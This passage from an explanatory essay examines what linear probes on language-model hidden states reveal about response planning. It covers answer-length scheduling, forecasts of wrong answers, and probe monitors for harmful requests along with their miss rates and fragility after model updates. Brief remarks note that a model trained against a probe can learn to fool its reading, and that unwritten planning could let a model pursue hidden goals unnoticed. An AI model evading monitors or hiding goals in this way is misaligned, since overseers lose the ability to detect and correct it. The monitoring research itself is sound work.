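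Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end. But Barez and colleagues warn that erasure is often imperfect, and Elazar's procedure removes only what a linear probe can find. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the removal step with two newer methods that are expected to remove the property more precisely. Repeatedly retraining the probe also matters, because a new probe may find the same property along another direction. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

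Some interventions give evidence against the sceptics' view. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then got better at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects, which suggests the probe had found information the model used.

Researchers can also combine probes with activation patching. Barez and colleagues describe taking only the part of a hidden state that lies along the probe's directions and patching it into a run on another input. With Dong and colleagues' stories, a researcher could take that part from a story in which the model introduces a parrot and patch it into one with an owl. If the owl became a parrot, the model would be using the information the probe detects. That would answer the objection that the model may not use this information, but only for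 that layer and token. If the owl didn't change, the researcher may just have patched the wrong layer or token.

### The researcher chooses the label

Barez and colleagues turn many of these lessons into six standards for probing research. Researchers should compare probes with random-label controls, use the simplest probe that works, intervene to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, report results across layers, distinguish claims about what a model encodes from claims about what it uses, and repeat the experiment with different seeds and data splits. Dong and colleagues follow most of these standards but omit the random-label controls and the interventions.

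Belinkov also points out that researchers have to choose a property before training a probe for it, a problem none of the six standards addresses. This limits them to properties with labels and steers them towards those they already think are relevant, which can bias their conclusions. A probe for four animals will always output one of the four. If the model has settled only on "a talkative friend for the car", the probe may still output "parrot", because talkative animals in the training stories were often parrots. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model had chosen an animal.

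Belinkov mentions one attempt to avoid starting from a fixed list of categories. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) had a probe form its own categories while predicting a broader property. Some were familiar, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others aren't labeled in standard datasets. But Belinkov calls this an isolated effort, and response-planning probes still start from a fixed list.

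Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address a related problem, which is that a probe can't show which of several correlated properties it has picked up. Their encoding probe reverses the direction of prediction. It starts from a list of known properties, such as word identity and grammatical category, and tries to reconstruct the hidden state from them. The researchers then leave out one property at a time:

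contribution of a property = variance unexplained without it − variance unexplained with all properties

Suppose the full list leaves 40% of the variation in hidden states unexplained. If leaving out the speaker's identity raises this to 42%, and leaving out the speech sounds raises it to 50%, then identity contributes 2 percentage points and speech sounds contribute 10. These numbers are on the same scale, unlike the scores of two ordinary probes.

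Shen and colleagues found that predicting features from hidden states, as ordinary probes do, can give a very different impression from predicting hidden states from features. In a standard speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but the sounds contributed more to the hidden states than the speaker did. In a version of the model tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still decode sounds from the top layers, where the sounds explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states. Predicting hidden states from features also supported some older probing results. In BERT, grammatical features helped to reconstruct the hidden states even when features of the words themselves were already included.

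The encoding probe makes it easier to separate correlated properties, but researchers still choose which properties to include, and the probe can't measure the contribution of any they leave out. Shen and colleagues also stress that their method is observational. A property that contributes little to the hidden state may still have a large effect on the output. For example, the choice between options A and E could account for very little of a hidden state and still determine the answer.

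### Predictable without planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply the sceptical argument to response planning. They say that Dong and colleagues equate successful probing with planning, and they give a counterexample. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need to plan because it only has to add two to the last number. A model that always writes the same token is even more predictable, and it doesn't plan either.

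Dong and colleagues' weak sense of planning is too broad, because it includes the counting model, unless "non-trivial" prediction also means predicting better than the text allows. A defender of response planning could object that such cases are unusually easy, since anyone can continue the sequence from the visible text and a text-only baseline would expose the problem, but without that added requirement the definition would still include them.

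Hanna and Ameisen want a definition that makes a claim about cause and effect, partly because a model that plans without writing its plan down could pursue hidden goals unnoticed. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word or concept at some point after the next token.
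- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits.

One example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. For backward planning, the representation of "Austin" would also have to cause the model to write "is". This is unlikely, because "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was.

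The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" differs because the model has to write "an" before "accountant". If its representation of "accountant" causes it to choose "an" over "a", the representation meets both conditions. In the couplet about fright, the representation of "night" would meet the backward condition if it led the model to write about dawn.

The backward condition may be too strict as a test of whether hidden states make a model more transparent, though it fits the everyday idea of a plan, which includes the steps as well as the goal. A hidden state at the end of the prompt might fix the answer as B before the model writes an explanation that would have suited any of the options. That state isn't a plan by this definition, because it doesn't shape the explanation, but it would still let someone anticipate or change the answer. Hanna and Ameisen themselves found that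 some Qwen-3 models could control a couplet's rhyme in advance without clearly preparing for it in the preceding words.

Anyone who wants an explanation will find the forward condition harder to give up, because a state that doesn't affect the answer can't be part of the reason for it.

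## The case that prediction is useful without explanation

An operator who only wants a warning that an answer will be long or wrong doesn't need either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the weak sense of planning is enough for that. This third position involves no claim to explain anything, but it does require the probe to be right often enough on the inputs it will receive in use, and the consequences of its mistakes to be tolerable. An operator can measure the probe's accuracy and the consequences of its mistakes without knowing how the model works.

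### Scheduling requests by expected length

A server can write only a limited number of answers at once. If it takes requests in order of arrival, a few very long answers hold up many short ones. Serving the short ones first lowers the average wait, but the server has to predict which answers will be short.

In *LEAP*, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) predict an answer's length with a linear probe that has only 4,097 parameters. The probe takes one hidden state, from a late layer at the last token of the prompt, and predicts the square root of the length, so that a few very long answers don't dominate the training. As the model writes, the scheduler subtracts the tokens already written from the predicted length and favours the requests with the fewest tokens left. An answer predicted to run to 500 tokens, with 450 already written, therefore goes ahead of a new one predicted to run to 100.

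In a test with Qwen3-8B, this cut the average delay from 251 milliseconds per token to 64. The best competing predictor, a separate model that read only the text of the prompt, cut it to 76, so about 94% of the improvement was available without using hidden states. Some of the probe's remaining advantage may come from running on a CPU, while the text predictor took up time on the language model's GPU. These were single runs on a shared machine. Long requests waited longer than they would have if requests had been handled in order of arrival.

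Better predictions didn't always help either. When Yan and colleagues updated the forecast as the model wrote, the average error on the same kind of conversation fell from 155 tokens to 142, but the extra computation made the average response take 9% longer.

*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets its forecast from a small draft model that many systems already run to propose tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The paper reports a 34.8% reduction in the time within which 99% of short requests finish.

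Long chains of thought are harder to rank. In *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026), a hidden-state predictor for Qwen3-32B had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 on competition maths problems, which means it put about 67% of pairs in the right order. On programming tasks its correlation was 0.56 (78% of pairs), slightly below the 0.60 of a predictor that used only the prompt. Scheduling can tolerate errors of this size because a wrong prediction usually just makes someone wait a little longer.

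### Predicting wrong answers

A forecast that an answer will be wrong is more useful, because the operator can then look up documents, pass the question to a stronger model or ask a person. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could make this forecast from the question alone. The study used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and asked open-ended questions so that a model couldn't score by guessing a multiple-choice letter.

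The researchers saved the hidden state at the last token of each question and then let the model answer. To build the probe, they subtracted the average hidden state for questions the model answered wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly, following the same method as for steering. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. They used TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, both to learn the direction and to choose the layer. About 2,560 questions were enough to match the result from all 48,540.

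They then applied the same direction to other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a text-only baseline on the same TriviaQA results, using a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model as input. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test questions | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Text only, Llama 3.3 70B | Probe, range over six models | Text only, range over six models |
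|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text-only baseline beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe was usually better on other kinds of questions. On simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", the baseline did worse than chance for five models, presumably because it had learned which trivia topics are hard, and that doesn't help with arithmetic. Hidden states are therefore more useful to an operator who doesn't know exactly what kind of question to expect, and may be unnecessary otherwise.

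The exception is GSM8K, where the probe for the largest model did no better than chance. The probe failed to transfer from trivia to maths, but probes trained on maths problems can predict errors in maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for a small Qwen maths model, compared with 0.64 for a text-only predictor based on word frequencies. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that correctness in recalling facts and correctness in reasoning may lie along different directions. They also found that the directions learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which they take as a sign that some of these probes had picked up cues specific to one dataset.

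A score of 0.4 ranks a question above one with 0.3, but it isn't a probability. Before telling users that "answers like this one are wrong 40% of the time", an operator would have to check how often past answers with similar scores were wrong. The score also misses confident mistakes. Questions that models said they didn't know the answer to tended to get the lowest scores. But Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's year of birth as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores among its wrong answers about people. A low score is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the check.

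Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which model should answer each question. They trained one probe per model and picked the model with the highest value of:

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

Cost runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight the operator gives it. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their chances of answering an easy question correctly are 90% and 95%, the cheap model scores 0.88 (0.90 − 0.2 × 0.1) and the expensive one 0.75 (0.95 − 0.2 × 1). On a hard question, with chances of 30% and 85%, the cheap model scores 0.28 and the expensive one 0.65.

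On the MATH dataset, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard maths competition, it matched the best model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. The saving on GSM8K was larger still, but a cheap model was already as accurate there as the most expensive one (94.5% against 94.4%), so an operator could have saved as much by comparing the two averages, without training a probe.

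An operator's gain from hidden states also depends on how good the text-only alternative is. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for its probe on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.78 for a text baseline. A gain of 0.03 is small if the operator has to build special access to the model's internals to get it.

### Flagging harmful requests cheaply

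Some companies screen incoming requests for signs of misuse. A second language model can do this well, but running one on every request takes a lot of computation, while a probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts a linear probe on every layer of Gemma-3-27B at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at about 8 billion. The probe figure looks too low, since Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, which would give about 667,000 at two operations per number. Even then, the 4-billion-parameter model would need about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe.

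*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed report from a company. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. These probes classify the request, not the coming answer, so they are not evidence of response planning. But they are a good test of whether a prediction can be useful without an explanation of the mechanism behind it.

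Their main problem was prompt length. They trained mostly on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but users can send Gemini about a million tokens. If someone hides a 50-token attack in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the attack barely changes the score of a probe that averages over all tokens. The simplest averaging probe missed 99% of such attacks. An "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

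The researchers solved this by scoring each stretch of ten tokens and taking the highest score. The table compares this "selected" probe with the plain attention probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge that reads the request and classifies it in words.

| | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
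| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
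| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe mostly solves the length problem, but it still misses over two fifths of the attacks that another model rewrote as stories. Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, since a long prompt has more chances to contain something that looks suspicious. One variant caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

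Kramár and colleagues therefore combine a probe with a language model that handles only the cases where the probe is uncertain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Overall error is a weighted average in which the researchers chose to count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare.

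### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. So:

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of 100 flagged requests are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If the operator could reduce false alarms to that rate and still catch the same 95 harmful requests, about 9% of flagged requests would be harmful.

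The probe in this example is still useful. It narrows a million requests to about 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 that matter, so a slower and better check only has to run on 1% of the requests. But an operator who suspended the account behind every flagged request would nearly always punish the wrong person.

This is much less of a problem when forecasting wrong answers, because wrong answers are common. Suppose a model gets 300 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and a much weaker probe flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 350 answers in total, and 210 of them (60%) are wrong.

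### When the inputs or the model change

All of these error rates come from particular test data and a particular version of a model. The third position's greatest weakness is that if nobody knows why a probe works, it is hard to predict when it will stop working.

Probes can perform much worse when the topic or wording changes. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests had over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper suggests that they had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), probes that predict correctness from hidden states lost 0.299 in AUROC outside their training domain, which would reduce a score of 0.80 to chance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truthfulness probes on statements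 with typos, negations or the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and concluded that the representations these probes read depend on how closely a statement superficially resembles the model's training text. Length probes have similar problems, though Yan and colleagues' probe recovered most of its ranking ability on non-English requests by learning from completed answers.

Letting a model reason for longer also makes its success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information was probably still there in a more complex form. But the same type of network reached only 0.67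 at the middle level, so it isn't a dependable fix. This matters because operators use long reasoning for hard questions, where they most want a warning.

Updating a model can also make existing probes less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes to the new versions. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, it fell by that much in 43–54% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast, using models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

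The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, probes that detect personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan found that new probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the hidden states but along a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by comparing the hidden states of both model versions on the same prompts. This worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a success.

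An operator who checks only AUROC can also miss a rise in false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of a harmful-request probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. In the example with a million requests, a rate of 15.12% would mean about 151,000 false alarms for the same 95 real ones.

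The operator can easily repair this by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the new version and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. This brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all of Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons. But it doesn't show whether the probe still catches harmful requests, and checking that requires examples already labelled as harmful.

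A defender of prediction can fairly say that all this calls for maintenance, not a theory of the model. The alternatives aren't obviously more robust either. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper language model that Kramár and colleagues also tried as a judge, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of those in long prompts, and nobody can fully explain its outputs. I think this shows that probes are not uniquely brittle, but a real gap remains.

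An operator can only test for changes that someone has thought of, and knowing what a probe picks up would help predict which changes will break it. The probe's reading may also stop being informative if developers use it as a training target, because a model can learn to change the reading without changing the behaviour behind it.

### What a warning lets an operator say

Suppose a company blocks a student's question about a famous security breach because a probe flagged it. The company can truthfully tell her that an automated check flagged the question. It can also tell her how often the check flags harmless questions of this kind, if it has measured this on the current version of the model. That rate was about 7% for the probe Kramár and colleagues selected. The company can't tell her that she was planning an attack, since most such alarms may well be false. It also can't tell her which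 part of the question caused the alarm or how to rephrase it, because the score doesn't contain that information.

The same limits apply to a warning about a wrong answer. If the operator has compared scores with past results on similar questions, it can tell a user, for example, that about 40% of answers with this score turned out to be wrong. That may be reason enough to get a second opinion before acting on the answer. But the user still doesn't know whether this answer is wrong or what the mistake is, and the operator can find out only by checking the answer.

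## Does the probe find a plan or only the prompt?

A probe that predicts a long answer may have detected something about the coming answer, or only that the question is hard, which a teacher could often tell by reading it. Dong and colleagues' scores are consistent with both explanations because they compared their probes with chance, not with a predictor that reads the prompt.

### What a hidden state can add to a prompt

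A model's weights don't change while it answers, so the same prompt always produces the same hidden state at its last token. If X is the prompt, H is that hidden state and Y is any attribute of the answer, then H = f(X) for some fixed function f, and it follows that

I(H; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This rule, the data-processing inequality, means the hidden state can't contain more information about the answer than the prompt does. Anyone with the probe and a copy of the model could get the same predictions from the prompt alone, by running the model on it and applying the probe to the hidden state.

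A probe can show that some information has become easy to read. The prompt "What is 37 times 54?" already determines the correct answer, 1,998, but a linear predictor given only the digits can't multiply them. If a linear probe recovers 1,998 from the last hidden state, the model has done the multiplication by then.

A text-only baseline tests how well a simpler model can make the probe's predictions from the prompt alone. The result depends on the model used, since one that only counts words is much weaker than one that can interpret a maths problem.

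Another model's hidden states make a stronger comparison. For example, one could give Llama's prompts to Olmo, a model from a different developer, and train a probe on Olmo's hidden states to predict the length of Llama's answers. Olmo may represent the question's topic and difficulty, but it hasn't computed anything about what Llama in particular will write. If Olmo's states predict Llama's answers as well as Llama's own states do, the probe on Llama probably relies on information about the question.

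Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues came close to this test when they predicted whether a model would answer wrongly. They compared their probe with a text-only baseline that used another model's summary of each question. The probe usually beat the baseline on unfamiliar kinds of questions, though not on familiar ones, so it used some information that wasn't in the summary. The same comparison matters for claims that a model has chosen its answer before it writes out its reasoning.

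### How much of an answer's length is in the question

For answer length, *How Much is Left?* comes closer than Dong and colleagues to showing whether a probe finds a plan or only the prompt. The researchers sampled answers, instead of using greedy decoding, from three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. They kept only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens, then used a linear probe to predict each answer's total length from the hidden states of all layers at the last prompt token.

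For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths problems in GSM8K, they also built linear text-only predictors that used prompt length, the words in the prompt (with rare words counting for more), or both. The last column shows each predictor's improvement over a constant guess, as a share of the largest improvement possible given the model's own randomness.

| Predictor of the answer's length | Average error in tokens | Share of the distance covered |
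|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every question | 58.7 | 0% |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 | 26% |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 | 28% |
| Both | 50.5 | 34% |
| Hidden states at the end of the prompt | 42.3 | 69% |
| Other answers to the same question | 34.8 | 100% |

The researchers estimated the limit in the last row by sampling ten new answers to each of 1,319 questions and using the median length of nine to predict the length of the tenth. All ten answers start from the same hidden state, so a probe on that state can't predict which will be longer. Comparing each answer with the median of all ten gives 30.0 tokens instead of 34.8, and the true limit lies between the two. With 30.0 as the limit, the probe covers 57% of the distance.

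The surface features lower the error by 8.2 tokens and the hidden states lower it by 16.4, so half of the probe's gain can be obtained from the question's length and vocabulary alone. The other half needn't come from a plan. A list of words doesn't record their order, so it can't distinguish a two-step problem from a five-step problem that uses the same words. The probe also received about 135,000 numbers per prompt, compared with about 5,000 for the text predictor. A better text predictor might close much of the remaining gap. In Yan and colleagues' scheduling test, a model given only the prompt did almost as well as the probe.

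Llama's answers to these questions average about 230 tokens, and a typical answer differs from the median for its question by 30 to 35 tokens. So by the end of the prompt, the model has "settled" at most a range of lengths. Greedy decoding hides this variation because it produces the same answer each time.

A model can have a rough estimate of its output's length and still control that length poorly. *LARFT* attributes models' failure to meet requested word counts to the lack of an internal representation of length, but a representation with an average error of 42 tokens would also be too imprecise for models to meet them.

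The best scores in *How Much is Left?* are the weakest evidence of planning. In one artificial task, a model must count down from a number to zero and write nothing else. For Llama, the probe's average error was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for a constant guess. But the number in the prompt fixes the length, so the model doesn't need a plan, just as in Hanna and Ameisen's counting example.

On the five natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from a constant guess. The researchers ran the text-only comparison for only one model on one of these datasets, so it isn't clear how much of the gain elsewhere comes from surface features.

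### Tracking length while the model writes

The researchers trained a second linear probe to predict, at every token of the answer, how many tokens remain. They compared it with a countdown that starts with the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's average error was 36.6 tokens and the countdown's was 44.0. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's error was lower than the countdown's by more than a token in 13 and higher by more than a token in 5.

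Hidden states from the middle of an answer therefore often give a better estimate than the first one. The text written by then might also improve the estimate, since a reader who sees that a solution has reached its last step can revise their guess. The text-only predictor was given only the prompt, so it doesn't test this possibility.

The researchers also trained the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. Its error was 66.5 tokens when they shuffled labels across answers and 67.6 when they shuffled them only within each answer, compared with 34.5 for the real probe from the same run and 70.2 for a constant guess. This rules out the possibility that the real probe only memorises random labels. The probe trained on labels shuffled within answers could still learn roughly how long each answer was overall, but that barely reduced its error, so most of the real probe's advantage comes from tracking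 how far along the answer is. That is useful to an operator, but it's weak evidence that the model had chosen the length in advance.

The researchers also tested each probe on datasets it hadn't trained on, and checked whether it beat a constant guess fitted to the new dataset. Probes trained on natural language beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 cases, and probes trained on counting beat it in 2 of 28. In both of those 2 cases, the probe had trained on counting up and was tested on counting down.

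The failures show that a probe can be accurate on one dataset by picking up something peculiar to it. The researchers suggest that the counting probes could use any direction correlated with the number in the prompt. A probe trained on natural language has no such shortcut, so it has to use something that works across many kinds of prompts. This makes its successes more interesting, but beating a constant guess is an easy test. A Llama probe trained on long reasoning problems had an error of 100.4 tokens on counting up, which is better than the constant guess (117.8) but much worse than a probe trained on counting up itself (35.1). A probe that only detected when an answer was nearly finished could also transfer to some extent.

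Models sometimes write "Wait" before correcting a mistake, which makes the answer longer. Qwen3-4B did this 55 times in 1,287 answers to GSM8K questions. The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average at these points, while it fell by 0.7 at comparable points in other answers. In one long answer, it rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

The jump could mean that the hidden state reflects a change in the work ahead, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text, which a text-only predictor could learn too. The researchers acknowledge this, since they matched the comparison points by position and by the probe's error on the answer, but not by word. A better test would compare uses of "Wait" that lead to long corrections with uses that lead to short ones. If the estimate rose more for the long corrections before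 the model had written them, the word alone couldn't explain the difference.

The researchers also steered Llama by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states at layer 24 while it answered GSM8K questions. The average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the strength and sign of the steering, compared with 227 without it. The answers remained fairly typical of the unsteered model, and at most 2.1% reached the 1,024-token limit. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were still correct.

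Steering at other layers gave less consistent results. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of them run to the length limit. The researchers picked layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing these results, and they didn't compare against random directions. They also steered at every token, using a direction from the probe that tracks remaining length. The push may therefore have worked by changing how likely the model was to stop at each point, which wouldn't require the model to have chosen a length at the end of the prompt.

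The study also lacks the comparison with another model's hidden states. The researchers avoid the word "plan" for their own results because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate when it writes. Their results do support the narrower claim that length is easier to predict from Llama's hidden states than from the prompt's word counts.

### Reading the next few words from one hidden state

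An earlier paper, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), studied a similar question about individual words. It tested how well a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, predicts the tokens after the next one. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the researchers wanted to know whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York".

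They first tried linear predictors and then a form of activation patching, in which they moved the state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as a polite request for more information, and checked whether the new run produced "York". Ordinary prompts didn't work well. The researchers got much better results by training an artificial ten-token prompt to bring out the later words. With that prompt, the top prediction for the token after the next matched GPT-J's own output more than 48% of the time. A text-only baseline built from counts of word pairs got 20.1%, and the linear predictors reached about 25% at the layer where the trained prompt did best.

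The gap between 20.1% and 48% is large, but part of it may come from the method. The trained prompt makes all of GPT-J a very powerful probe, and GPT-J has already learned that "York" often follows "New". Pal and colleagues also gave the new run the tokens in between, so its input included "New" when it had to predict "York". A fairer baseline would give GPT-J the same trained prompt and the word "New" but leave out the transplanted state. The linear predictors are less open to this objection, and they were only slightly better than word pairs.

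The test also favoured predictable text, because it included only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. When the model was at least 90% confident about that token, the method got the following one right 95% of the time, compared with 26% when confidence was below 30%. Most of what the method detects may therefore be familiar phrases. The method predicted no more than four tokens ahead, and Ma and Rui could not decode a token eight places ahead in ordinary text, which suggests that such information doesn't extend much further.

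### Features that happen to help later

Even if a hidden state contains information about later words, the model may not have computed it for their sake. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something at one token because it will be useful at later tokens, even if it doesn't help with the next one.
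- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help later as well.

Breadcrumbs might arise when a model is about to answer a hard maths problem. Information about the problem's difficulty may help the model choose an opening such as "Let's work through this step by step". The same information predicts a long answer, so a probe for answer length would work even if the model had done nothing to prepare for the later text.

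A probe can't distinguish these explanations, so Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens, because attention lets later tokens use earlier hidden states. The model can therefore learn to compute information before it is needed. The researchers blocked these adjustments to produce "myopic" models, which can still use earlier hidden states but never learn to make those states more useful for later tokens. If myopic models perform much worse than ordinary ones, pre-caching must matter.

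They first confirmed that the method can detect pre-caching. They gave small models a sequence of random numbers x and sometimes asked for the sum

sin(10x₁) + sin(10x₂) + … + sin(10x₁₀)

over the previous ten numbers. It's much easier to compute each sine when its number arrives than to compute all ten at once, but the sine is useless for the output at that moment. Ordinary models learned the task almost perfectly, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096 on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1.26. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26.

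A linear probe could also read sin(10x) from the ordinary models' hidden states as soon as the models had received x. The probe couldn't have computed the sine from x itself, because the two have almost no linear relationship (a correlation below 10⁻²⁰), so the model must have computed it. Response-planning studies rarely separate the input from the attribute so cleanly.

Natural language gave a different result. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, and measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts each next token better:

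| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens improves the score by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. About 94% of the benefit is therefore available without pre-caching, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Among Pythia models, the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest tested, so pre-caching may matter more in today's much larger models. However, these experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether a model prepares for the end of an answer hundreds of tokens away.

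Pre-caching is also weaker than planning in the everyday sense, because a model that stores sin(10x) has computed a value it may use later but hasn't chosen what to write.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every token, so if it learns to compute a feature because the feature helps at one position, it will tend to compute that feature at other positions too, whether or not it helps there.

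They tested this on a small model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares at any point have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet the model still represents them to some degree. The researchers estimated how much each training signal had contributed to these representations. The 95% confidence interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. Both contributed, but sharing probably contributed more.

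Circuit sharing could also explain some of the results on length. To stop, a model has to detect that its answer is complete. The weights that do this also run at every earlier token, where they might produce a rough estimate of the remaining length that the model never uses. A probe would then succeed even though the model had no plan. Rofin and colleagues didn't study answer length, so this is only a possibility.

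### Measuring the planning horizon without a probe

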